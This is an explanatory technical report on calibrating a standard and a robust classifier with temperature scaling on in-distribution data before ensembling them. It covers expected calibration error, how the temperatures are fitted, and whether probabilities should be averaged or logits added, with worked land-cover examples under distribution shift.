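# Calibrating classifiers on in-distribution data before ensembling: effects on accuracy under distribution shift

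## The accuracy trade-off under distribution shift, and the terms needed

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually measure its accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, but users then apply it to different data, such as patient data from another hospital, satellite readings from another continent, or photographs when the training set contained sketches. This change is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. Data from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution (ID) data. Data for the same task and classes but from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or shifted data.

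Several training methods reduce the loss of accuracy under distribution shift, but they often lower accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data. A developer who tries one can end up with two models, one better on ID data and the other better on shifted data, and no labels from the shifted data to choose between them. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposes using both. The ID-calibrated ensemble first adjusts each model's confidence to match its accuracy on ID data, then averages the two models' probabilities with equal weight. Neither step needs shifted data, and the ensemble often matches or beats both models on both kinds of data.

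### Land cover inside and outside Africa

Land-cover classification uses satellite measurements to identify whether a location is grassland, savanna or another type of terrain. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with six classes, and the main input is a time series from NASA's MODIS satellite instrument. All the labelled training data (about 16,000 examples) come from outside Africa, and the shifted data come from Africa. This split reflects a real difficulty, since some African countries cannot afford the surveys that produce labels.

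The standard model receives the satellite series together with climate data for the location, such as temperature. The robust model never receives the climate data as an input. It first learns to predict the climate data from the satellite series, using unlabelled locations both in and outside Africa, and only then learns land cover from the labelled examples. Kumar and colleagues took three trained copies of each and measured these average accuracies:

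| Model | Outside Africa (ID) | Africa (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 55.7% |
| Robust | 72.7% | 60.4% |

The robust model is 4.2 points less accurate than the standard model outside Africa and 4.7 points more accurate in Africa. If only one model can be used, the standard model is the better choice as long as fewer than about 47% of the inputs come from Africa. But a developer without African labels has only the left-hand column, where the standard model looks better. A map-maker who knows each location could switch models at the edge of the continent, but would need African labels to know that the robust model is better there. Kumar and colleagues find neither model attractive on its own, because the robust model is less accurate on ID inputs, which are most inputs in practice, and the standard model can fail under even a small shift.

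Xie and colleagues also trained a plain baseline, with no climate data and no pretraining. Over five runs it reached 75.9% outside Africa and 58.3% in Africa, against 76.6% and 54.8% for the model with climate inputs. The climate data therefore raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ID data and lowered it by 3.5 points on shifted data. This trade-off arises because climate is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the ID data but not reliably elsewhere. Xie and colleagues explain the mechanism with a linear model. Training always leaves some error in the weight on the climate variable, and the prediction is off by that error multiplied by the variable's value. Climate values far outside the training range therefore magnify an error that hardly mattered on ID data.

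Dropping the climate inputs accounts for only 0.7 points of the robust model's ID loss. Most of the loss appears when the pretrained model replaces the baseline. In the same five runs, the pretrained model scored 72.5% outside Africa and 61.0% in Africa. The pretraining also qualifies the claim that the method uses no shifted data. Calibrating and averaging use none, but this robust model was pretrained on unlabelled African locations. Those locations probably improved its accuracy in Africa. In a smaller experiment, pretraining on African data alone gave 59.3% in Africa and pretraining on non-African data alone gave 57.7%, although the error ranges overlap.

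### Standard and robust models

A standard model is one that developers train by minimising the average loss on ID data, a procedure also known as empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in that objective separates spurious features from dependable ones, so the model uses whatever predicts the label. A robust model is one that developers train or adapt so that it relies less on features that fail under shift. Kumar and colleagues took their robust models from five existing methods:

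- Removing spurious inputs: developers withhold the inputs they suspect, as with the climate data, and may pretrain the model to predict them instead.
- Training only the last layer: developers start from a pretrained network and fit only its final linear layer to the ID data, whereas the standard counterpart updates every layer.
- Zero-shot prompting of CLIP: this model, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text, classifies a picture by comparing it with prompts such as "photo of an apple", without any training on the task's own labels.
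- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation): training gives extra weight to the examples in which the spurious correlation is absent.
- CORAL (correlation alignment): training adds a penalty when the means and covariances of the model's internal features differ between domains, for instance between one set of wildlife cameras and another.

The trade-off is a tendency, and it has exceptions in the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used. On DomainNet, with sketches as the ID data and photographs as the shifted data, the robust model was also more accurate on the sketches (89.2% against 83.9%). It was also more accurate on the ID data of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits (94.5% against 90.4%). The standard model was more accurate on the shifted data of ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the thousand classes of the ImageNet image collection, with 71.5% against 61.9% for the robust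 model, zero-shot CLIP. "Robust" describes how a developer made the model, so a robust model isn't necessarily more accurate on every shifted dataset.

### From logits to probabilities

Most neural classifiers first compute one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns a vector of logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

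Suppose there are only three classes (grassland, savanna and forest) and a model computes logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts grassland, the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. Unless stated otherwise, the ensembles here have one standard and one robust model. They average the two models' probabilities for each class and predict the class with the highest average. A plain ensemble averages the models' original probabilities, while an ID-calibrated ensemble first calibrates each model on in-distribution (ID) data.

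### What calibration means

Calibration is agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident. Calibration also means adjusting a model to reach this agreement. Both senses are relative to a distribution, so a model can be well calibrated on data from outside Africa but poorly calibrated on data from Africa.

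The requirement has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is only that average confidence matches accuracy, so a model that is right on 72% of the ID examples should have an average confidence of 0.72 on them. Confidence calibration is stronger because it requires a match at every confidence level, so that for every value of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions with confidence $p$ are correct.

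Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common measure of how far a model falls short of confidence calibration. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

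Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. An invented example with 1,000 predictions and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.06, or 6%. Yet the model's average confidence over all 1,000 predictions is 0.72, and its accuracy is also 0.72. Underconfidence in the two lower bins cancels overconfidence in the top one, so the model is calibrated on average but not within each bin. With one bin instead of three, the ECE would be zero. The same cancelling can happen inside any bin, which is why binned estimates tend to understate the true error and why ECE figures from different numbers of bins are hard to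 compare. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins.

Confidence calibration still doesn't account for which class the model predicted. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, construct a case with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, both with confidence 0.6. The prediction of disease 1 is right 20% of the time, and the prediction of disease 2 is always right. Overall accuracy is therefore 60% and the ECE is zero, even though 0.6 is far from the true accuracy for both kinds of patient. Top-label calibration rules this out by requiring confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class. Among patients for whom the model predicts disease 1 with confidence 0.6, 60% must have disease 1.

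Gupta and Ramdas found this difference in a ResNet-50, a common image network, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy nearly agreed, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Across four network designs, the calibration error that accounts for the predicted class was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Some papers use "top-label" for what this report calls confidence calibration.

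Calibration of the full probability vector is stricter still. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then of all the inputs for which it outputs 0.6 for grassland, 0.3 for savanna and 0.1 for forest, 60% are grassland, 30% savanna and 10% forest. Top-label calibration constrains only the 60%, so the remaining inputs could all be forest. This hardly matters for a single model's prediction, but an ensemble adds the models' probabilities for each class, so it can predict a class that neither model ranks first.

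Kumar and colleagues assume full-vector calibration on in-distribution data when they prove that calibrated models combine well, but their practical procedure enforces only the weakest condition, that average confidence matches accuracy. According to Gupta and Ramdas, full-vector calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, and the land-cover task has six.

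### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to calibration in 2017 by showing that neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. They linked this to training, where a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence in them, and that extra confidence isn't justified on new data.

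Temperature scaling, the simplest of the remedies they compared, did best on most datasets. It divides all of a model's logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. Developers fit $T$ on labelled data held out from training and then use the same value for every input. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, a temperature of 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and all classes approach equal probability when $T$ is very high. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ nears zero.

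For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this one number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did not help on the Reuters news dataset, where the ECE was already below 1%. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the idea for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958. They call it the most popular method for calibrating classifiers today, and the widely used library scikit-learn now includes it.

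Temperature scaling never changes which class a single model predicts. It divides every logit by the same positive number, so if grassland has a higher logit than savanna before scaling, it still does afterward. The exponential function preserves that order, and the softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so grassland also keeps the higher probability. This holds for every pair of classes, every input and every positive temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all methods that transform the logits linearly, only temperature scaling leaves every possible prediction unchanged.

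The standard land-cover model therefore has 76.9% accuracy outside Africa and 55.7% in Africa at any temperature, and the robust model has 72.7% and 60.4%. Kumar and colleagues found that calibrating the two models before ensembling them makes the ensemble more accurate on average across datasets, with most of the gain on shifted data. Calibration can thus change the ensemble's predictions even though it changes neither model's own predictions.

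## How to fit the two temperatures and combine the models

An ensemble's prediction depends on how large each model's probabilities are, and a temperature changes exactly that. The two temperatures therefore affect how much each model counts when the models disagree. Kumar and colleagues choose them with labelled ID data alone, in five steps:

1. Hold out labelled ID examples that neither model has seen in training.
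2. Run both models on these examples, store the logits, and compute each model's accuracy.
3. For each model separately, find the temperature at which its average confidence on the held-out examples equals its accuracy.
4. On a new input, divide each model's logits by that model's temperature, apply the softmax, and average the two sets of probabilities.
5. Predict the class with the highest average.

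Step 3 solves one equation per model. With $z_i$ for the model's logits on held-out example $i$, and $n$ held-out examples, the equation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right)_k = \text{accuracy}$$

Step 4 then computes

$$p_{\text{ens}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{std}}(x)}{T_{\text{std}}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{rob}}(x)}{T_{\text{rob}}}\right)$$

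The held-out examples have to be new to both models. A model would be more accurate on its own training examples than on new data, so a temperature fitted on them would leave it overconfident elsewhere. The same two temperatures apply to ID and shifted inputs.

Fitting takes very little compute because the search reuses the stored logits. Running the ensemble takes about twice the compute of one model, since every new input has to go through both. The method also works with services that return probabilities without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$.

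### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a task has two classes, A and B. Only the difference between the two logits then matters. If $d$ is the logit for A minus the logit for B, the softmax gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

The model favours A when $d$ is positive and B when $d$ is negative. The size of $d$ is the logit gap.

Suppose the standard model's gap is 6 on every held-out ID input, whichever class it favours, and that 88.1% of its predictions are correct. (Real gaps vary between inputs, which matters when comparing ways to fit $T$.) Before calibration its confidence is 0.998, almost 12 points too high. A temperature of 3 reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.881, which matches the accuracy, so $T_{\text{std}} = 3$.

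The robust model has a gap of 1.7 on every held-out input, which gives a confidence of 0.846. Its accuracy is also 84.6%, so $T_{\text{rob}} = 1$.

Now take a shifted input on which the standard model favours A by 6 and the robust model favours B by 3:

| Ensemble | P(A), standard model | P(A), robust model | Average P(A) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.998 | 0.047 | 0.522 | A |
| ID-calibrated | 0.881 | 0.047 | 0.464 | B |

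Calibration changes the ensemble's prediction from A to B. The standard model still predicts A and the robust model still predicts B, but the standard model is no longer the more confident of the two. Whether B is correct depends on the kind of shift.

After calibration, the ensemble still predicts the standard model's class when the two models disagree on an ordinary ID input, because the standard model's gap is 2 and the robust model's is 1.7. On the shifted input, the robust model's gap is 3, which is large enough to change the ensemble's prediction. Without calibration, its gap would have to exceed 6 to do so.

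### Why bisection finds the temperature

Bisection is a way to solve an equation by repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. It works here because average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential. The confidence on one input becomes

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}}$$

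Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit, so every difference $z_{\max}-z_j$ is zero or positive. Raising $T$ brings each nonzero exponent closer to zero, which makes its term in the sum larger, while the other terms stay at 1. The sum therefore grows and the confidence falls, unless all the logits are equal, in which case the confidence is the same at every temperature. Since no input's confidence can rise with $T$, the average falls too.

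At temperatures near zero, the average confidence approaches 1, unless some inputs have ties for the top class. At very high temperatures it approaches $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The 2023 paper on expectation consistency, discussed below, gives the high-temperature limit as zero, but $K$ probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below $1/K$. Exactly one temperature therefore solves the equation whenever the model's accuracy is between $1/K$ and 1. Any useful model has accuracy above $1/K$, which is what random guessing achieves when the classes are equally common.

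For the standard model in the example, the target is 0.881. A search that starts with the range from 1 to 8 goes as follows:

| Range for $T$ | Midpoint | Confidence at midpoint | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 0.791 | too low, so reduce $T$ |
| 1 to 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.899 | too high, so raise $T$ |
| 2.75 to 4.5 | 3.625 | 0.840 | too low, so reduce $T$ |
| 2.75 to 3.625 | 3.19 | 0.868 | too low, so reduce $T$ |
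| 2.75 to 3.19 | 2.97 | 0.883 | too high, so raise $T$ |

After ten steps, the remaining range is less than 0.01 wide. If the first range doesn't contain the answer, the developer can widen it until the confidence is above the target at one end and below it at the other.

### Matching confidence or minimising log loss

The more common way to fit a temperature, which Guo and colleagues used, is to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the average of $-\log p$ over the held-out examples, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the true class. The penalty for an example is small when $p$ is high and very large when $p$ is close to zero.

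*Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed matching confidence to accuracy instead, and called this accuracy temperature scaling. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same rule under another name. We call the rule "confidence matching".

The two rules impose similar conditions. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the temperature with the lowest NLL, the model's actual log loss equals the log loss it would have if its own probabilities generated the labels. Confidence matching makes the model's average confidence equal its actual accuracy, and average confidence is the accuracy the model would have in that same case.

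With two classes, the difference is easy to write down. Let $g_i$ be the size of the logit gap on held-out example $i$, let $p_i$ be the model's confidence at temperature $T$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it's wrong. The conditions are

$$\text{confidence matching: } \sum_i (c_i - p_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{NLL: } \sum_i g_i\,(c_i - p_i) = 0$$

NLL weights each example by its gap, so it responds most to examples on which the model is very confident. If all the gaps are equal, as in the worked example, both rules give the same temperature.

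They can disagree when the gaps vary. Suppose half of the held-out inputs have a gap of 2 and an accuracy of 70%, while the other half have a gap of 10 and an accuracy of 90%:

| Rule | Temperature | Confidence at gap 2 | Confidence at gap 10 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matching | 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| NLL | 4.2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

No single temperature fits both halves. Confidence matching gets the average confidence right, but confidence is too low on one half and too high on the other. Minimizing NLL gives a closer fit on the large gaps, but leaves average confidence 3 points below accuracy. The ECE is about 5% with both rules, so neither is clearly better calibrated.

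Each rule has advantages. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities minimise its expected value. With enough data, minimising it gives the temperature that brings the model's probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. NLL also uses the probability of the true class when the model predicts another class. Confidence matching uses only the top probability, although the ensemble later adds the two models' probabilities for every class.

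Confidence matching needs only two averages, accuracy and confidence. Both are taken over numbers between 0 and 1, so a fairly small sample estimates them well, whereas a few confident mistakes can have a large effect on NLL. Luo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Even with unlimited data, confidence matching can leave more calibration error than the other methods they compared, because a model's average confidence can match its accuracy without the model being calibrated. But in the worst case it loses less when data is scarce.

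Choosing between NLL and confidence matching has made little difference on real image data. Clarté and colleagues fitted temperatures with both rules for eight networks on three datasets. The temperatures from the two rules differed by at most about 8% (1.07 for NLL against 1.16 for confidence matching). The ECE differed by at most half a percentage point, and was never worse with confidence matching.

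Clarté and colleagues found a larger difference between the two rules on synthetic data. They trained a logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of a class follows a smooth S-shaped curve. When the true label probabilities followed that curve, the two rules gave nearly the same ECE. When the labels were instead coin flips within a middle range and certain outside it, the temperatures differed by about 30%. Confidence matching had the lower ECE in every synthetic case they tested, which they attribute to NLL's implicit assumption that a softmax model generated the labels.

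Kumar and colleagues chose confidence matching because they read the experiments of Luo and colleagues as showing that it works better than the usual rule, minimising NLL. The evidence is weaker than this reading implies, because the large advantage appears when privacy requirements force data holders such as hospitals to add random noise to whatever they reveal about their patients. In those tests, on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the median ECE was 2.9% for confidence matching and 6.0% for NLL. Confidence matching needs less information and so less noise, which would favour it. Without the privacy requirement, Luo and colleagues report only that their method performs on par with methods that use the whole validation set. They also fitted the temperature on labelled examples from the corrupted images, which a developer without labels from the shifted data can't do.

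### How many labelled examples to hold out

Kumar and colleagues fitted each temperature on 500 examples. The main source of error is the accuracy estimate. If the true accuracy is $a$, its standard error on $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 500 examples, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points at 90% accuracy and about 1.9 points at the standard land-cover model's 76.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to half a point at 90% accuracy would take 3,600.

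An error in the measured accuracy causes an error in the fitted temperature. In the worked example, the standard model's measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the measurement were one standard error too high, the fitted temperature would be 2.8 instead of 3, and if it were one standard error too low, the temperature would be 3.2. The average probability of A on the shifted input would then be 0.471 or 0.457, respectively, and the ensemble would predict B either way. The prediction would flip back to A only if the temperature fell below 2, which would require a measured accuracy above 95.3%, about five standard errors above the true value.

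If all gaps are equal, as in this example, fitting the temperature on 500 examples gives it a standard error of roughly 7% to 10% for any accuracy between 77% and 99%. That is about as large as the biggest difference Clarté and colleagues found between the two fitting rules on real data, so with 500 examples, sampling error is a bigger concern than the choice of rule. Both matter mainly on inputs where the ensemble is close to a tie.

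The ID calibration errors that Kumar and colleagues report, measured on separate test data, suggest that 500 examples are often enough:

| Model | ID ECE before calibration | ID ECE after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, standard | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Land cover, standard | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Land cover, robust | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet, standard | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, robust | 2.4% | 2.3% |
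| CivilComments, robust | 10.2% | 8.1% |

The 500 examples can't include one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the ECE still ended up low. This is possible because the fit estimates only one number. The robust land-cover model was already well calibrated, and its ECE rose slightly, as one would expect from sampling error when there is little to correct.

Using more examples wouldn't remove all the calibration error on CivilComments, a task of detecting toxic online comments. After calibration, the robust model's average confidence on ID test data was 87.0% and its accuracy was 86.3%, but its ECE was still 8.1%. Overconfidence at some confidence levels must therefore have cancelled underconfidence at others, and one temperature chosen to match the average could not correct both.

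A held-out set with no errors is a more serious problem. If a model classifies every held-out example correctly, the target confidence is 1, which no positive temperature can reach. The search therefore pushes the temperature towards zero, where the model puts all its probability on one class. Mattei and Loureiro show that the same thing happens with NLL. The ensemble would then always predict that model's chosen class, because averaging would give that class a probability of at least 0.5 and leave at most 0.5 for all the others combined.

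This is unlikely at ordinary accuracies, but a model with 99.5% accuracy has about an 8% chance of making no errors on 500 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at or above 1, so that calibration can never raise a model's confidence. They also mention a form of smoothing that has an effect similar to adding a few imaginary errors to the data. Holding out more examples also helps.

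### Which calibrators keep a model's predictions unchanged

Unlike temperature scaling, some calibration methods can change a model's own predictions. A developer who used one of them would have to measure the two models' ID accuracy again after calibration, and any change in the ensemble's accuracy could come from the altered models instead of from the way they combine.

Matrix scaling is the most general linear method. It replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ numbers, before applying the softmax. Vector scaling is simpler. It multiplies each class's logit by its own number and adds another. Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities. All three can change the order in which the classes are ranked. For example, adding 0.5 to the savanna logit and leaving the others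 unchanged ranks savanna above grassland on every input where its logit was less than 0.5 below grassland's.

The theorem of Mattei and Loureiro mentioned earlier, that only temperature scaling avoids this, comes from an exact condition. A linear method leaves the prediction unchanged for every possible set of logits only if

$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^{\top} \quad\text{and}\quad b = \gamma\mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

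Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $\alpha$ is any list of $K$ numbers and $\gamma$ is any single number. Such a method multiplies every logit by $\beta$ and then adds the same amount, $\alpha^{\top}z + \gamma$, to each. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the method is equivalent to temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$.

The result follows from looking at ties, since a method that preserves predictions must also preserve ties for the top class:

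- When all the logits are zero, every class ties. The transformed logits are then just $b$, so all the entries of $b$ must be equal.
- When two classes tie for the top, their transformed logits must be equal too, whatever the other logits are. The rows of $W$ for these two classes can therefore differ only in the two columns that belong to those classes, by $+\beta$ in one and $-\beta$ in the other.
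- Comparing three classes at a time shows that $\beta$ must be the same for every pair, which gives the form above.

The theorem applies to every possible input. A particular matrix scaling might change no predictions on one dataset, but that wouldn't guarantee the same for new inputs, especially shifted ones. Matrix scaling also has far more parameters to estimate, about a million on ImageNet, and 500 examples can't determine that many without strong restrictions. Mattei and Loureiro note that carefully restricted versions can compete with temperature scaling, but they recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers.

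More flexible methods that preserve predictions have to be nonlinear. One option is to use a small neural network to set a different positive temperature for each input. Another is to average the probabilities from several temperatures. Both keep the order of the classes on every input but have more parameters to fit.

Histogram binning is also nonlinear. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each prediction's confidence with the accuracy in its bin. This corrects only the predicted class's probability, so with more than two classes the developer would need another rule to set the other probabilities before averaging, whereas temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities at once.

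### Adding logits instead of averaging probabilities

Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that adds the two models' calibrated logits. It is useful here because it shows more directly what the temperatures do. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_{\text{std}}}{T_{\text{std}}} + \frac{z_{\text{rob}}}{T_{\text{rob}}}$$

Multiplying this whole expression by a positive number doesn't change which class comes first. Multiplying it by $T_{\text{std}}$ gives

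$$z_{\text{std}} + \frac{T_{\text{std}}}{T_{\text{rob}}}\,z_{\text{rob}}$$

Only the ratio of the two temperatures affects the ensemble's predictions, so calibration can change them only when the temperatures differ. If both models need a temperature of 3, the calibrated ensemble makes the same predictions as the uncalibrated one, even though both models were badly overconfident. In the worked example the ratio is 3, and the ensemble predicts B on the shifted input for any ratio above 2.

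The ratio also reduces the error caused by a small held-out sample. If the sample is unusually easy for both models, both accuracies will be too high and both temperatures too low, but part of this error cancels in the ratio. How much cancels depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same inputs.

Another way to rewrite the sum is to make the two weights add up to 1. Multiplying by $T_{\text{std}}T_{\text{rob}}/(T_{\text{std}}+T_{\text{rob}})$ gives

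$$w\,z_{\text{std}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{rob}}, \qquad w = \frac{T_{\text{rob}}}{T_{\text{std}}+T_{\text{rob}}}$$

Calibrating the models and adding their logits is therefore the same as taking a weighted average of the original logits, with weight $w$ on the standard model. In the worked example, $w = 1/(3+1) = 0.25$. On the shifted input, the weighted gap is $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 3 = -0.75$, which favours B. With equal weights, the gap would be $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which favours A.

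A model can be more accurate and still get less weight. The standard model is more accurate on ID data, but its logits get only a quarter of the weight because they are three times as large as its accuracy justifies. A tuned ensemble also uses a single weight, but its weight is the one that maximizes accuracy on ID validation data.

### With two classes, both rules give the same prediction

For a two-class task and two equally weighted models, averaging probabilities and adding logits always predict the same class. Let $u$ be the standard model's calibrated gap, $d_{\text{std}}/T_{\text{std}}$, and $v$ the robust model's, with positive values favouring A. Write $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ for the probability of A at gap $u$. The average favours A when

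$$\sigma(u) + \sigma(v) > 1$$

Since $1 - \sigma(v) = \sigma(-v)$, this is the same as $\sigma(u) > \sigma(-v)$. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, this holds exactly when $u > -v$, or $u + v > 0$, which is also when the summed logits predict A.

Under the same condition, the ensemble predicts the same class as the more confident model whenever the two models disagree. Before calibration, the standard model's confidence on the shifted input is 0.998 and the robust model's is 0.953. After calibration, they are 0.881 and 0.953, so the ensemble's prediction switches from the standard model's class to the robust model's.

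The equivalence explains a pattern in the results of Kumar and colleagues. Four of their tasks have two classes: Cropland (detecting farmland in satellite images), CelebA, CivilComments and Waterbirds (telling waterbirds from landbirds). On all four, the reported accuracies of the two equally weighted rules are identical, on both ID and shifted data and with or without calibration. On shifted CelebA, for example, both rules score 76.9% without calibration and 77.6% with it.

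The two rules are no longer equivalent when the weights are unequal. Suppose the standard model has a weight of 0.25 and favours A by 6 logits, while the robust model has a weight of 0.75 and favours B by 1. The weighted logit gap is $1.5 - 0.75 = 0.75$, so averaging logits predicts A. The weighted average probability of A is 0.45, so averaging probabilities predicts B. The two rules can therefore give tuned ensembles different accuracies on two-class tasks. On CelebA's ID data, the accuracies are 94.8% for logits and 95.0% for probabilities.

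### With more classes, the rules can disagree

Adding logits and averaging probabilities can give different predictions once there are three classes. Suppose both temperatures are 1, and the logits for grassland, savanna and forest are 4, 3 and 0 from the standard model and 1, 3 and 4 from the robust model. The added logits are 5, 6 and 4, so adding logits predicts savanna, which each model ranks second, one logit below its top class. The average probabilities are 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36, so averaging probabilities predicts grassland.

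Here the result depends on the temperatures themselves as well as their ratio. If both were 3, savanna would still win when the logits are added, but it would also win when the probabilities are averaged, because the averages would be 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31. The formula for the weight $w$ is therefore exact for added logits and for averaged probabilities with two classes, but only a rough guide for averaged probabilities with more than two.

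Adding logits amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities, so one model can all but rule out a class by giving it a probability near zero. With averaging, each model can contribute at most 0.5 to any class, and a class can still win when one model gives it almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared the rules after calibration on ten sets of shifted data with more than two classes:

| Shifted data | Averaged probabilities | Added logits |
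|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| DomainNet (photographs) | 86.1% | 84.4% |
| iWildCam (animals at new camera sites) | 66.3% | 66.1% |
| Living-17 (new kinds of known animals) | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| STL (objects from another image collection) | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Entity-30 (new kinds of known objects) | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Land cover (Africa) | 60.8% | 61.2% |
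| ImageNetV2 | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| MNLI (logical relation between two sentences) | 73.2% | 73.6% |

Adding logits is more accurate on five of the ten datasets, but never by more than 0.4 points. On land cover, the 0.4-point difference is well within the reported error of 0.8 for each figure. Averaging is more accurate on four datasets, including by 1.7 points on DomainNet and 4.2 on ImageNet-R. Mean accuracy over all ten is 72.4% for averaging and 71.9% for adding. On ID data, the two rules never differ by more than 0.3 points.

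Kumar and colleagues recommend averaging the models' probabilities because they found it a bit more reliable on shifted data, though they admit that this might seem strange. The table supports a modest preference for averaging, but nearly all of that support comes from two datasets. Averaging may help because it limits each model's contribution. If a model fails on a shifted input and gives the true class a very low logit, averaging prevents that mistake from cancelling the other model's evidence. The researchers' mathematical analysis, however, covers adding logits, which is easier to study.

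## Why calibrated models combine well, and under which shifts the argument holds

On a two-class task, when the two models disagree, the ensemble predicts the class chosen by the more confident one. After calibration this is a sensible rule for ID inputs, because each model's confidence then matches how often it is right. It's less obvious why the rule should work on shifted inputs, where both models are usually miscalibrated again. Kumar and colleagues give an argument that covers both cases for ensembles that add logits, under assumptions about the models, the classes and the kind of shift.

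### Independence given the label

The main assumption is that the two models' outputs are conditionally independent given the label. With $s$ for the standard model's logits, $r$ for the robust model's and $y$ for the true class, this means

$$P(r, s \mid y) = P(r \mid y)\,P(s \mid y)$$

Two accurate models will often agree because both depend on the label. The assumption allows this but rules out any further connection between them. If the standard model mistakes one savanna for grassland, the robust model must be no more likely to make a mistake on it than on any other savanna.

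Kumar and colleagues motivate this assumption with research on simplicity bias, which found that ordinary training often produces models that rely only on simple spurious patterns. Robust training steers a model away from those patterns, so the two models might use different features and make unrelated mistakes. The assumption concerns only the models' outputs, so both models can compute complicated functions of the same input. It must hold on both ID and shifted data.

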